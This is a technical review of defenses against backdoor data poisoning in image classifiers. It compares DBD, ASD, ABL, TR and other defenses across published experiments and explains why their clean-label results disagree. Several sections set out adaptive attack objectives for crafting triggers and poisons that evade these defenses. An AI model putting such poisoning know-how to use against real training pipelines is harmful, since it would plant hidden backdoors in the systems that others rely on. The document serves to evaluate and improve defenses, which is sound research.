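The two readings are partly compatible because the losses come from different networks. In DBD's second stage, the encoder has ideally learned nothing about the trigger, so the loss measures whether the label fits the content. In ABL, the network has trained on all the labels and has probably learned the trigger, so a very low loss may mean that the image contains it. DBD's reading becomes less safe in stage 3, when the whole network trains with labels and starts to resemble the one in ABL. If a backdoor forms then, DBD accepts the images that ABL would isolate.

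A defense that distrusts low losses can also flag clean images, because these can be easy to learn too. Xu and colleagues tested three clean-label attacks with 2,500 poisons each (50% of the target class, 5% of the training set). CGD flags the 10% of images with the lowest loss, which is 5,000 images, so at least half of them must be clean. CGD limits the damage by giving unlearning a small weight and pulling the network's predictions for these images towards CLIP's.

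In the same tests, ABL kept the ASR at 5.2% or less for all three attacks, while DBD failed against all three and ASD against two. But ABL's clean accuracy was 5 to 11 percentage points lower than without a defense. Neither rule is safe against an attacker who knows it, because the attacker can design poisons that fall at the end of the loss ranking that the defense treats as clean.

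## How do these defenses perform against clean-label attacks, and why do the results disagree?

In 2022, DBD seemed to stop clean-label attacks as well as dirty-label ones. Huang and colleagues tested it against the label-consistent attack, and the ASR stayed below 0.5%. Gao repeated the test a year later with a similar result. But when Xu and colleagues ran the label-consistent attack against DBD in 2025, they measured an ASR of 98.3%, almost the same as with no defense. They also tested SIG and CTRL, which got past both DBD and ASD.

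The three groups used different numbers of poisoned samples, different target classes and possibly different triggers, so their results don't necessarily conflict. It is harder to tell which of these differences determines whether DBD works.

### Early tests found almost no backdoor

Huang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with "cat" as the target class and a 2-by-2-pixel square as the trigger. They varied the number of poisons and how far the adversarial perturbation could change each color value, on a scale of 0 to 255:

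| Perturbation limit | Poisons | ASR, no defense | ASR, DBD | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 levels | 300 (6% of the target class, 0.6% of the training set) | 92.20% | 0.46% | 95.34% | 91.88% |
| 16 levels | 1,250 (25%, 2.5%) | 99.33% | 0.01% | 94.90% | 89.67% |
| 32 levels | 300 (6%, 0.6%) | 97.69% | 0.15% | 94.94% | 90.04% |
| 32 levels | 1,250 (25%, 2.5%) | 99.19% | 0.34% | 94.82% | 91.45% |

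The 0.01% is lower than expected for a model that ignores the trigger. With 89.67% clean accuracy and evenly spread errors, such a model would mistake about 1.1% of the triggered images for cats, or roughly 100 of the 9,000 test images from other classes. DBD's model mistook only about one. Perhaps it had learned to treat the trigger as a sign that an image is not a cat, which could happen if it guessed other classes for the distorted cats in stage 3. Or it may rarely have predicted "cat" for any image, which would also help explain the lost accuracy. The number of clean images from other classes that it mistook for cats would help distinguish these explanations, but Huang and colleagues don't report it.

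Gao used the same target class and trigger, a perturbation limit of 16 levels, and again poisoned 25% of the target class. He also ran the attack on German traffic signs (GTSRB), on 30 ImageNet classes and on photos of 30 people from VGGFace2, a face dataset. The table shows the ASR:

| Dataset | No defense | DBD | ASD | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| GTSRB | 100% | 0.3% | 0% | 2.3% |
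| ImageNet, 30 classes | 42.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| VGGFace2, 30 people | 98.9% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |

The ImageNet test was easier than the others because the attack succeeded on fewer than half of the images even without a defense. The results for ABL also somewhat overstate its performance, because Gao tried six values of its loss threshold for each attack and kept the best result. A real defender could not choose the best value this way without knowing the trigger.

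ASD kept the ASR low on CIFAR-10 across different seed images and poisoning rates. Across five random choices of its 100 clean seed images, the ASR averaged 2.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When Gao poisoned half of the target class (5% of the training set), the ASR was 0% with the 16-level limit and 1.3% with the 32-level limit. When he poisoned only 6% of the class (0.6% of the training set), the ASR was slightly higher, at 3.1% and 2.0% respectively.

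### Which part of DBD stopped the attack?

Huang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of DBD, using 1,250 poisons and the 32-level limit:

| Version | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 99.19% | 94.82% |
| Encoder trained with labels, then the rest of DBD | 98.50% | 90.70% |
| Label-free encoder, classifier trained with cross-entropy | 5.87% | 82.08% |
| Label-free encoder, classifier trained with symmetric cross-entropy | 5.43% | 81.81% |
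| The same, with the classifier then tuned on the trusted pool | 1.44% | 77.44% |
| Full DBD | 0.34% | 91.45% |

The drop to 5.43% is the most informative result. The classifier had by then trained on all 1,250 triggered cats with their labels, without using the split or the guessed labels. If the trigger had been clearly represented in the encoder's features, the classifier could have linked it to "cat". Some of the remaining 5.43% must be ordinary errors. A model without a backdoor and with 82% accuracy would have an ASR of about 2% if its errors were evenly spread, and probably more for a class as easy to confuse as cats. The same version of DBD had an ASR of 5.12% against BadNets, which used the same square.

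The 98.50% shows that the later stages could not make up for a bad encoder. MixMatch's crops, blended images and averaged guesses can weaken a trigger, but they did not remove the backdoor that the encoder had already learned. The result in this test depended mostly on label-free feature learning, as it had against BadNets.

The choice of label-free method hardly mattered. The ASR was 0.19% when MoCo-V2 replaced SimCLR and 0.17% when BYOL did. It was 0.15% and 0.14% with two other losses designed for wrong labels.

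These results are good evidence that a SimCLR encoder can fail to learn a small square in one corner, even if the square appears only on cats. They provide much less evidence about triggers that survive random crops.

### The attack was strong but easy to disrupt

With standard training, the label-consistent attack was hard to stop. Huang and colleagues tried activation clustering, which groups images by their features and discards suspicious groups. It discarded about 10,000 images but none of the 1,250 poisoned ones, and a standard model trained on the rest had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.75%.

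Yet some simple measures defeated the same attack. ShrinkPad, for example, leaves the poisoned model unchanged. It shrinks each test image by 10% and fills the empty space with black pixels, which moves the trigger slightly. This cut the ASR to between 10% and 13%. Against WaNet, which warps the whole image, ShrinkPad reduced the ASR only to 85.59%.

Gao found other signs that the label-consistent attack was fragile. Training with CutMix stopped it almost completely. With no defense, its ASR was only 7.2% on MobileNet and 2.3% on DenseNet-121. When Gao gave ASD only ten clean seed images in total, the attack's ASR was still just 3.6%, while Blend and WaNet exceeded 99%.

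The early success against clean-label attacks may therefore be partly due to which attacks were tested. A small square trigger in one corner is easier to handle for a defense that relies on cropping, and neither Huang and colleagues nor Gao tested DBD against SIG or CTRL, whose patterns cover the whole image.

### Three clean-label attacks against four defenses

Xu and colleagues tested DBD, ASD and ABL against all three attacks on CIFAR-10. They also included D-BR, a 2022 defense that they group with DBD and ASD as a method based on representation learning. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a shared collection of code and test results for 20 attacks and 32 defenses, instead classifies D-BR as a method for repairing a trained model that may contain a backdoor. Its results are therefore weak evidence on whether learning features without labels works.

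The table shows the ASR for each clean-label attack, followed by averages for the three types of attack in the study. The six dirty-label attacks are BadNets, Blend, WaNet, BPP, IAB and SSBA. IAB and SSBA create a different trigger for each image. The two label-only attacks, FLIP and GCB, change training labels but not the training images.

| Attack | No defense | DBD | ASD | D-BR | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
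| Label-consistent | 98.4% | 98.3% | 9.8% | 1.7% | 5.2% |
| SIG | 93.9% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 49.6% | 0.4% |
| CTRL | 95.9% | 57.8% | 89.3% | 98.3% | 2.4% |
| **Average, three clean-label attacks** | 96.1% | 84.5% | 66.2% | 49.9% | 2.7% |
| **Average, six dirty-label attacks** | 97.0% | 34.6% | 23.8% | 39.2% | 45.6% |
| **Average, two label-only attacks** | 99.6% | 4.3% | 81.1% | 61.1% | 99.8% |

A defender would not have noticed the failures by checking clean accuracy. It was between 89% and 93% for DBD, ASD and D-BR in all nine clean-label tests, compared with about 93.5% without a defense.

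Xu and colleagues give the poisoning rate for clean-label attacks as 50% without saying what it is a share of. They probably mean half of the target class, because a clean-label attacker can poison only that class, which makes up 10% of CIFAR-10. Their results table lists a rate of 5%, which matches half of the target class (2,500 images) as a share of the training set. Another of their tests supports this reading. At a stated rate of 10%, clean accuracy without a defense fell to about 84% for both SIG and the label-consistent attack, roughly nine points lower than at 1%, as would happen if every image of the target class contained the trigger and the model no longer recognized the class without it.

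### How much of the failure is due to clean labels?

Judging by the averages, correct labels seem to make an attack harder for DBD and ASD to stop, but easier for ABL. DBD did best when the attacker changed only labels, worse when the attacker changed both labels and images, and worst when all the labels were correct, as one would expect of a defense that withholds labels.

With so few attacks, though, the averages depend heavily on individual results. DBD's average of 34.6% for dirty-label attacks comes almost entirely from Blend (100%) and BPP (99.9%), while the other four were at 2.6% or less. Clean labels can't explain those two failures. They may not fully explain the three clean-label failures either, since SIG and CTRL, like Blend and BPP, use triggers that affect the whole image.

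A rough calculation shows that the pattern is weak. Of the nine attacks that alter images, five had an ASR above 50% against DBD, including all three clean-label attacks. Of the 126 ways to pick five attacks from nine, 15 include all three clean-label attacks, so this would happen about 12% of the time by chance. Three of the nine attacks had an ASR above 50% against ASD, and two of those were clean-label. At least two would be clean-label about 23% of the time by chance.

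ASD also complicates the explanation because it has no separate stage of label-free feature learning, yet SIG reached 99.5% against it and CTRL 89.3%. A defense of this kind can therefore fail even without an encoder that merges the trigger with the target class before training uses any labels. Easily recognized poisons, such as SIG's, can keep their labels or get them back as pseudo-labels.

In DBD, the backdoor could have formed in stage 1, stage 3 or both. Xu and colleagues argue that removing labels doesn't help because the model can still learn the trigger from correctly labeled images, but they didn't examine DBD's encoder separately. Such a test could freeze the encoder after stage 1 and train a classifier on clean images only. If triggered images were still classified as the target class, the encoder would already contain the backdoor.

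CTRL did worse against DBD than SIG and the label-consistent attack did. This is odd because CTRL's trigger is designed to survive label-free training and worked on SimCLR encoders with far fewer poisons, while the other two attacks were not designed for such training. DBD's third stage may have weakened the link between trigger and class, as fine-tuning on clean images did to a limited extent in the original CTRL tests.

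### Why did DBD stop the label-consistent attack twice and then fail?

The disagreement about the label-consistent attack is mostly about DBD. ASD, D-BR and ABL all kept its ASR below 10% in the tests by Xu and colleagues, so the attack was not unusually strong against every defense. The DBD tests differed in several ways:

| | Huang and colleagues | Gao | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of the target class (of the training set) | 6% and 25% (0.6% and 2.5%) | 25% (2.5%) | 50% (5%) |
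| Target class | Cat | Cat | Airplane |
| Trigger | 2-by-2-pixel square | 2-by-2-pixel square | Not stated |
| Perturbation limit | 16 and 32 levels | 16 levels | Not stated |
| Label-free training | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs | Not stated |
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | PreAct-ResNet18, a close variant |
| ASR with DBD | 0.01% to 0.46% | 0.1% | 98.3% |

The number of poisons is a plausible cause of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues used twice as many as Gao and colleagues. Wu and colleagues tested DBD on CIFAR-10 with the same network as Xu and colleagues, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. The ASR rose with the poisoning rate for most attacks, which they attribute to DBD's filter missing more poisons when there are more. But Huang and colleagues saw no consistent increase in ASR between 300 and 1,250 label-consistent poisons, and they report that DBD still prevented backdoors when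 they poisoned 20% of the training set. None of the three groups in the table ran DBD against both 1,250 and 2,500 label-consistent poisons with everything else unchanged.

**Target class.** Cats are hard to recognize, which may have kept most triggered cats out of DBD's trusted pool. Airplanes are usually easier, so more triggered airplanes could keep their labels. Gao varied the target class for ASD, and with "airplane" the ASR was only 0.7%. This doesn't show how DBD would perform, because ASD starts from clean images and selects its trusted images differently.

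The disagreement may come from where the trigger was placed. Huang and colleagues tested DBD against BadNets squares in five positions and in sizes from 1 to 16 pixels, and the ASR never exceeded 1.41%. But each of those triggers was in a single place. Turner and colleagues also used a four-corner version of the label-consistent trigger, which survives random crops much better. If Xu and colleagues used the four-corner version, the trigger would have appeared far more often in both of the views of an image given to DBD's encoder. The effect on the results could be large, but none of the three groups compared the two versions.

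Doubling the perturbation limit from 16 to 32 levels made almost no difference in tests by Huang and colleagues, so a limit in this range is unlikely to explain the result by itself.

Huang and colleagues shortened the label-free training stage to save computing time. Gao trained ten times longer and still got an ASR of 0.1%, so longer training is not enough to create this backdoor with a small square and 1,250 poisons. Xu and colleagues probably trained for about as long as Gao, though this is inferred only from running times. In both cases, the stages before semi-supervised training took 1.9 times as long as the semi-supervised stage, while 100 epochs of label-free training would give a ratio closer to 0.2. This suggests that Gao's results differ from those of Xu and colleagues for some reason other than training length.

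**Code.** Xu and colleagues used the BackdoorBench version of a defense whenever there was one, and BackdoorBench includes DBD. Its version may differ from the original in details that matter, but a basic misunderstanding of the method is unlikely because Baoyuan Wu worked on both DBD and BackdoorBench. ASD is not among the 32 defenses in the 2024 collection, so Xu and colleagues probably used Gao's own code for it. This may partly explain why the two groups' results for the label-consistent attack are much closer for ASD than for DBD.

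To test these explanations, one could start from the settings of Huang and colleagues and change one thing at a time until DBD fails. But some changes could matter only in combination. For example, poisoning half of a class and using a four-corner trigger might together create a backdoor even if neither does so alone.

### DBD tends to work almost completely or not at all

The results for dirty-label attacks help to narrow down the causes. All three groups poisoned 5% of the training set in these tests, so a different number of poisons can't explain where they disagree:

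| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ASR with DBD, Huang and colleagues | ASR with DBD, Gao | ASR with DBD, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.96% | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| WaNet | 0.39% | 0% | 2.6% |
| SSBA | Not tested | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Blend | 1.73% | 0.7% | 100% |
| IAB | Not tested | 100% | 0.0% |

Xu and colleagues' version of DBD stopped BadNets, WaNet, SSBA and IAB. IAB had defeated DBD in Gao's test, so Xu's version wasn't simply weaker than Gao's. Evidently, something other than clean labels or the number of poisons can determine whether DBD stops an attack or fails completely.

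Even Gao's results for one attack varied this much between datasets. Blend's ASR against DBD was 0.7% on CIFAR-10, 99.9% on GTSRB, 100% on ImageNet and 0.7% on VGGFace2. The poisoning rate was always 5%, but the trigger was a cartoon cat on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and random noise on ImageNet and VGGFace2.

Intermediate results are rare for DBD. Gao's main comparison tests it 18 times, with six attacks on three datasets, and Xu and colleagues add 11 tests on CIFAR-10. The ASR was below 10% in 20 of these 29 tests, above 97% in eight, and 57.8% in the remaining one, which used CTRL.

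DBD's repeated splitting may explain why the results disagree, because it lets in more poisoned samples once the network starts to learn the trigger. A small early difference, perhaps from a slightly different trigger, target class or random starting point, could then lead to opposite outcomes.

If so, a single run is weak evidence of how reliable DBD is against a given attack. Wu and colleagues point out that attack results often vary a lot with the random choice of images to poison. Gao repeated the ASD tests with different seed images, but neither he nor the other two groups report repeated runs of DBD against clean-label attacks. The 0.01% and the 98.3% could both be typical of their settings, or one of them could have come out differently in a second run.

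Random variation is a less likely explanation for ASD. Xu and colleagues measured 9.8% for the label-consistent attack, far outside the spread of Gao's five runs, so a difference in the two groups' settings probably affected the results. Gao tested half of the target class and tested "airplane", but not both together.

### ABL's results don't fit together either

ABL has done well against clean-label attacks in every test so far. Its developers reported an ASR close to zero for SIG and the label-consistent attack, Gao measured 1.3% on CIFAR-10, and Xu and colleagues measured at most 5.2%. But these numbers are hard to reconcile with what Wu and colleagues found when they examined the 500 images that ABL isolates for unlearning.

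When they poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with the label-consistent attack (50% of the target class), all 500 images ABL isolated were clean, but at 10% (the whole target class), all 500 were poisons. They attribute this difference to the gap in loss between poisons and clean images early in training, which grows with the poisoning rate. They conclude that ABL can't remove the backdoor at 5% because it has no poisons to unlearn.

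Xu and colleagues used the same dataset and type of network, apparently the same poisoning rate, and probably the same ABL code, yet their ASR was 5.2%. ABL's developers had also succeeded with only 500 poisoned samples (10% of the target class, 1% of the training set), where the gap in loss should be even smaller.

Different settings could explain why the results disagree. Gao found ABL sensitive to its loss threshold. Wu and colleagues saw little effect when they varied one of ABL's main settings, but they tested this only on BadNets and Blend.

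ABL might also have lowered the ASR for the wrong reason, by making the network rarely predict "airplane" for any image, with or without the trigger. This could happen if ABL isolated mostly clean airplanes and made the network unlearn them. Airplanes make up 10% of the test images, so clean accuracy would drop by up to ten points. In the test by Xu and colleagues, ABL's clean accuracy against the label-consistent attack was 82.1%, 11.3 points lower than without a defense. This explanation is speculation, but the accuracy for each class would test it.

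There is stronger evidence that ABL works against SIG. Xu and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.4% and a clean accuracy of 88.2%, and ABL's developers had also stopped the attack when it used a fifth as many poisoned examples.

### Attacks missing from these tests

The tests of DBD and ASD described here include only three of the clean-label attacks covered earlier: label-consistent, SIG and CTRL. There are reasons to expect that feature-collision and hidden-trigger poisons would lose their effect when the defender trains a new encoder without labels. But Huang, Gao, Xu and their colleagues didn't test DBD or ASD against these poisons, and the 20 attacks in BackdoorBench don't include them.

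Sleeper Agent, Narcissus and COMBAT are missing as well. Narcissus would be an especially useful test, because its trigger covers the whole image and makes it look more typical of the target class. A bird image with this trigger would probably have a very low loss, so DBD would keep its label.

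## What happens when the attacker knows how samples are split?

The attackers in these comparisons did not design their poisons to evade DBD or ASD. A real attacker could read the published code, run the defense on a similar dataset, and adjust the poisons until the defense classifies them as clean. The usual threat model allows this, since the attacker can simulate the victim's training on a surrogate model.

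Abbasi and colleagues list this as a weakness of ASD, because an attacker who knows how samples are split can optimize poisons until their losses or features resemble those of clean images. In most published tests of such adaptive attacks, however, the defense still works. These results are more reassuring if the attacks were strong.

### What the attacker can aim for

An attacker who knows DBD could try to make the poisons form their own cluster in the encoder's features. The classifier could then link that cluster to the target class in stage 2, when all the labels are back in use.

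The attacker can also target the split by making poisons whose losses behave like those of clean images. These poisons enter the trusted pool and keep their labels. Alternatively, the attacker can place the poisons near the target class in feature space. Even if the defender removes their labels, the model will probably predict the target class again.

The attacker also needs to know which defense to expect, since DBD treats low-loss samples as clean, while ABL and CGD treat the lowest-loss samples as suspect. Poisoned samples between the 20% and 50% marks would pass every loss test if all three defenses used the same ranking. But the losses come from differently trained networks, so a poisoned sample in the middle of one ranking may be at the end of another.

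### DBD against poisons that form their own cluster

Huang and colleagues tested the clustering approach on CIFAR-10. Their attacker has the entire clean dataset, knows the network's structure, and trains a surrogate encoder $g$ on the clean images. The attacker then looks for a trigger $t$ that solves

$$\min_t \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x} \|g(G(x;t)) - \bar g'\|_2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \|\bar g' - \bar g_j\|_2.$$

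$G(x;t)$ is one of the $M$ poisoned images, $\bar g'$ is the average of their features, and $\bar g_j$ is the average for clean images of class $j$. The first term draws the poisons together, and the second moves them away from all $K$ classes, including the target class.

The trigger covered all 32 by 32 pixels, and the attacker didn't have to keep it inconspicuous. Huang and colleagues allowed this because they consider it very hard to make poisons cluster in self-supervised learning. DBD reduced the ASR from 99.70% without a defense to 1.02%, with a clean accuracy of 93.21%.

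They describe the trigger as able to replace an image's content completely, but some of each original image must have remained visible here. Otherwise, all triggered test images would be identical, and the ASR could only be 0% or 100%. They don't report the trigger's strength.

Huang and colleagues think the attack failed because the victim's encoder starts from different random weights, so a trigger optimized for the surrogate loses much of its effect. The trigger still created a nearly perfect backdoor in an undefended model, but the separate cluster apparently didn't transfer.

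### ASD against poisons with small gradients

Gao gives the attacker similar knowledge, namely the full dataset and the victim's architecture. His main adaptive attack targets ASD's last step, which trains a temporary copy of the network on all the labels and trusts the images whose loss falls least. For one small training step with learning rate $\beta$, the fall in the loss of image $i$ is approximately

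$$\Delta_i \approx \beta \, \nabla \ell_i \cdot \bar g,$$

where $\nabla \ell_i$ is the image's own gradient and $\bar g$ is now the average gradient of the batch. Poisons share a trigger and a label, so their gradients tend to point the same way and their losses fall together. An attacker can hide this by making their gradients small.

Gao's attacker trains a clean model and then optimizes a full-image trigger $\delta$ on it for 200 steps. Writing the size of a gradient as a norm, the objective is

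$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{poisons}} \|\nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\| \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{clean}} \|\nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\|.$$

Gao intends this to narrow the gap between poisons and clean images from both sides. But the attacker can't change the second term, because it doesn't contain the trigger and the model is fixed, so the optimization only shrinks the poisons' gradients.

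When the trigger could change each color value by up to 32 levels, the ASR was 99.8% without a defense and 1.4% with ASD. Gao also ran the attack against DBD and ABL at four trigger strengths. The table shows the ASR:

| Largest change per color value | ABL | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 8 levels | 99.7% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 16 levels | 99.8% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 32 levels | 99.4% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

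Gao gives an undefended ASR only for 32 levels, so the rates at 4 levels may be low only because the trigger was too faint. The attack clearly could work at 8 and 16 levels, because it defeated ABL there. ABL's clean accuracy also fell to 71.6% and 75.1%, perhaps because ABL had isolated and unlearned clean images.

DBD's almost complete failure at 32 levels is the most informative result here, because the attacker had optimized the trigger against ASD's last step, which DBD doesn't have. The 1.02% that Huang and colleagues measured therefore reflects their particular attack more than optimized full-image triggers in general.

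Gao's second adaptive attack targets the pseudo-labels. The attacker optimizes the trigger so that the average features of the poisons match those of clean target-class images:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \Big\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{poisons}} g(x+\delta) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{target class}} g(x) \Big\|_2.$$

The ASR was 99.9% without a defense and 1.5% with ASD. This objective compares only averages, so it can be met without any poison being near a bird. For example, the two averages can match if half the poisons lie on one side of the birds and half on the other. The model would then be unlikely to classify any of the poisons as "bird".

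Gao attributes both failures to poor transfer from the surrogate. A gradient that is small on one finished model may be large at another point in training, and ASD's changing pools and semi-supervised loss take the network through many states. ASD also kept the first attack's ASR below 5% when the attacker trained the surrogate with a semi-supervised loss, so matching the type of loss wasn't enough.

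He adds that MixMatch's image alterations and guessed labels help destroy the trigger. They can't be the whole explanation, because DBD uses MixMatch too.

### TR diverts the backdoor instead of sorting the images

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Trapping and Removing (TR), which trains on all the images with all their labels. Because TR doesn't split the samples, an attacker has no split to exploit. TR adds a small second branch, the shortcut, that runs from the input to the classifier alongside the main network. The shortcut is supposed to absorb the backdoor during training, and the defender deletes the shortcut afterwards.

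The idea relies on simple patterns being easier to learn than objects. With five attacks, the shortcut had a higher ASR and a lower clean accuracy than the main network in the first epochs. Once the shortcut is ahead in learning the trigger, it also receives more of the training signal. Suppose the two branches' predictions are weighted equally, and the shortcut gives a triggered truck labeled "bird" a 50% probability of being a bird, while the main network gives it 1%. The cross-entropy gradient is then about 25 times as large on the shortcut's "bird" logit as on the main network's.

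Without further measures, the main network eventually learns the trigger too. When Zhu and colleagues trained both branches with only the classification loss, the main network's ASR averaged about 91% over five attacks. TR therefore adds four losses:

- one pushes the two branches' features for the same image apart;
- one pushes their predictions apart;
- one keeps each branch away from the average features that the other had for the image's class in the previous epoch;
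- one keeps the shortcut moving in the direction it has already taken.

TR also sets the weight of each branch separately for every image. If $E_o$ and $E_h$ are the entropies of the main network's and the shortcut's predictions, which are high when a branch is unsure, the main network's weight is

$$w_o = \frac{E_o}{E_o + E_h}.$$

The less certain branch gets more weight, which lets the main network learn easy clean images that the shortcut learned first. With equal weights, clean accuracy in a BadNets test was 82%, compared with about 90% for TR.

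The same rule at first sends poisoned samples to the main network, because the shortcut quickly learns to classify them with high confidence. The losses that separate the branches then push the main network toward a different prediction. For one BadNets sample with "airplane" as the target class, the shortcut ended up predicting "airplane" and the main network "ship", both with very high confidence.

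This could be a drawback when the poisons are correctly labeled, because the main network would learn to reject real airplanes that contain the trigger. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy on clean airplanes was 84.4% with TR on poisoned data, compared with 90.8% for a model trained on clean data. No other class lost more than 2.8 points. They don't name the attack, so the drop on airplanes may not come from clean-label poisons.

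### Three attacks designed against TR

In these tests the attacker has all the clean data, knows the victim's architecture, and may change each color value by at most 8 levels. The attacker trains the surrogate model and the perturbations together for ten epochs, with a separate perturbation for each poisoned image.

The first attack makes the poisoned images slow to learn. The attacker adjusts each perturbation to lower the surrogate's confidence on the image, which should keep the shortcut from learning the trigger early. The attack success rate was 99.99% before the defense and 0% with TR.

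For the second, the attacker builds a surrogate with both branches and raises the shortcut's loss on the poisons. This worked on the surrogate, where the ASR was 99.84% for the main network and 55.59% for the shortcut. But when the defender trained a new network with TR, the shortcut still learned the poisons, and the ASR was 0.01%.

The third attack keeps each poison's features close to those of the original image, to make the poisons harder for TR to separate. It was the most successful of the three, but its ASR was still only 1.90% with TR, compared with 80.84% before.

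These comparisons may lack an important control. The undefended ResNet-18 had 88.23% clean accuracy in the test with slow-learning poisons, but between 93.5% and 95.1% in Zhu and colleagues' other tests. The lower accuracy would fit a surrogate after ten epochs better than a victim after the usual 200. For the second attack, ASRs are reported for two branches, which can only come from a two-branch network like the surrogate.

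If all the "before" figures come from surrogates, it is unclear whether these poisons would create a backdoor in any newly trained network, with or without TR. Training an ordinary network on the same poisons would settle this.

An attacker may also be able to exploit TR without a surrogate. In the main tests, TR's shortcut had two blocks of layers. With one block or three, WaNet's ASR rose from 1.33% to above 80%, and IAB's rose from 1.06% to 86% and 65%, respectively. Both attacks use complicated triggers and include some triggered images with correct labels from other classes, which slows the shortcut's learning. The label-consistent attack stayed at about 1% with all three sizes. An attacker who knows TR might do better with a trigger that is hard for the shortcut to learn than with one optimized on a surrogate.

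### Attacks that remove the cluster

Many older defenses train an ordinary network on the suspect data and look for a separate cluster among images with the same label. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed two attacks that avoid creating such a cluster. Neither attack needs a surrogate model.

In Adaptive-Blend, the attacker adds the trigger to 300 CIFAR-10 training images (0.6% of the training set) from all classes and relabels only half of them as the target class. The other 150 keep their correct labels. A network that predicted the target class from the trigger alone would misclassify those 150, so it has to combine the trigger with the rest of the image.

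This weakens the backdoor, so the attacker uses a stronger trigger at test time. Training images contain a random half of the trigger's 16 pieces at 15% opacity, while test images contain all 16 at 20%. Adaptive-Patch similarly uses four small patches, putting one faint patch on each training image and two opaque ones on each test image.

SPECTRE, which Qi and colleagues call the strongest defense of this type, found 96.4% of the relabeled poisons in the ordinary Blend attack, 6.9% in Adaptive-Blend, and none in Adaptive-Patch. After the defender removed the suspected images and retrained, the ASR was still 69.0% for Adaptive-Blend and 94.8% for Adaptive-Patch. When the attacker left out the correctly labeled images, SPECTRE found 67.3% of the Adaptive-Blend poisons. The attacks were also much easier to detect when the attacker used 1,000 relabeled images.

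These results have limited relevance to decoupled training. The attacks aren't clean-label, because the backdoor depends on images with false labels, and Qi and colleagues did not test DBD. DBD might do well against these attacks. The trigger appears on images of all classes, so an encoder trained without labels has no particular class to merge it with. In stage 2, the relabeled images should have a high loss. Many of the correctly labeled images with the trigger could enter the trusted pool, where they would teach the network not to associate the trigger with the target class.

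Qi and colleagues tested how well ABL isolates these poisons. In both adaptive attacks, none of the 500 images it set aside were poisons. But only 0.4% were poisons with ordinary Blend and 4.2% with BadNets, so the small number of poisons probably mattered more than the adaptive attacks' new design.

Researchers sometimes count these attacks as adaptive tests of later defenses. In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) include both among three adaptive attacks against their defense, MeCa, and report an average ASR of almost zero over eight attacks. MeCa looks for images whose predictions don't change under small perturbations, but Qi and colleagues designed their attacks to hide clusters, so these tests don't show what an attacker who knows MeCa could do.

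### Is poor transfer a good reason to trust a defense?

| Defense | What the attacker optimized | ASR before defense | Clean accuracy before defense | ASR with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBD | Poisons form their own cluster | 99.70% | 94.96% | 1.02% |
| ASD | Poisons have small gradients | 99.8% | 94.8% | 1.4% |
| ASD | Average features match the target class | 99.9% | 94.9% | 1.5% |
| TR | Poisons are slow to learn | 99.99% | 88.23% | 0% |
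| TR | The shortcut fails to learn the poisons | 99.84% | 81.04% | 0.01% |
| TR | Features stay close to the original image | 80.84% | 75.58% | 1.90% |

Developers designed and ran all six tests on their own defenses. They know those defenses best, but they have little incentive to keep improving an attack until it succeeds. They also explain their results in similar ways, saying that the attacker optimized the poisons on one model and the effect didn't carry over to another.

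Other attacks, such as Sleeper Agent and BLTO, have largely overcome that problem by retraining the surrogate during the attack. BLTO is more relevant to DBD because it works on newly trained encoders that learn without labels.

Huang and colleagues optimized their trigger on a single trained encoder, and Gao optimized his on a single trained classifier. A stronger test would train the surrogate through the defense's own stages, repeat this from several random starting points, and update the trigger each time. This would be slow for DBD, since a single run took Gao almost 13 hours on CIFAR-10, but an attacker may need only a few runs.

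A low final ASR also doesn't show which part of the attack failed. In Gao's first test, the poisons may have had large gradients after all and lost their labels, or they may have entered the trusted pool but failed to make the network learn the trigger. A count of the poisons in the pool would show which happened, but Gao doesn't report one for this attack.

### Did the poisons keep their correct labels?

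None of the six tests clearly uses a clean-label attack. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Gao says whether the poisons kept their original labels. In Zhu and colleagues' formulas, every poison has the target label, but its image doesn't have to come from the target class.

The objectives of both of Gao's attacks also make more sense for mislabeled images. When the target class is birds, a clean model already has a small gradient for an easily recognized bird image, and the features of bird images already match those of the target class on average. So a clean-label attacker would nearly meet either objective without a trigger, and the optimization would do little to find one that the victim's model learns.

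Correctly labeled poisons can therefore pass a split without any optimization against it. An easily recognized bird with the trigger has a low loss on almost any competent model. A triggered truck labeled "bird" passes only if the attacker finds a perturbation that hides the mismatch from a network the attacker has never seen, so poor transfer protects the defender only against mislabeled poisons.

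The clean-label attacker instead has difficulty getting the model to learn the trigger. Narcissus and PCBA, a 2025 attack that chooses both the images and the trigger, were designed to address this without DBD or ASD in mind. Zhu and colleagues ran both attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Narcissus had an ASR of 73.6% against DBD and 92.2% against ASD, while PCBA had 87.1% against DBD and 92.3% against ASD. Both did far better against ASD than the two attacks Gao built to defeat it.

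Correct labels alone don't guarantee that an attack succeeds, though. In the same tests, SIG's ASR was only 1.6% against DBD and 1.1% against ASD, although it had defeated both defenses in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

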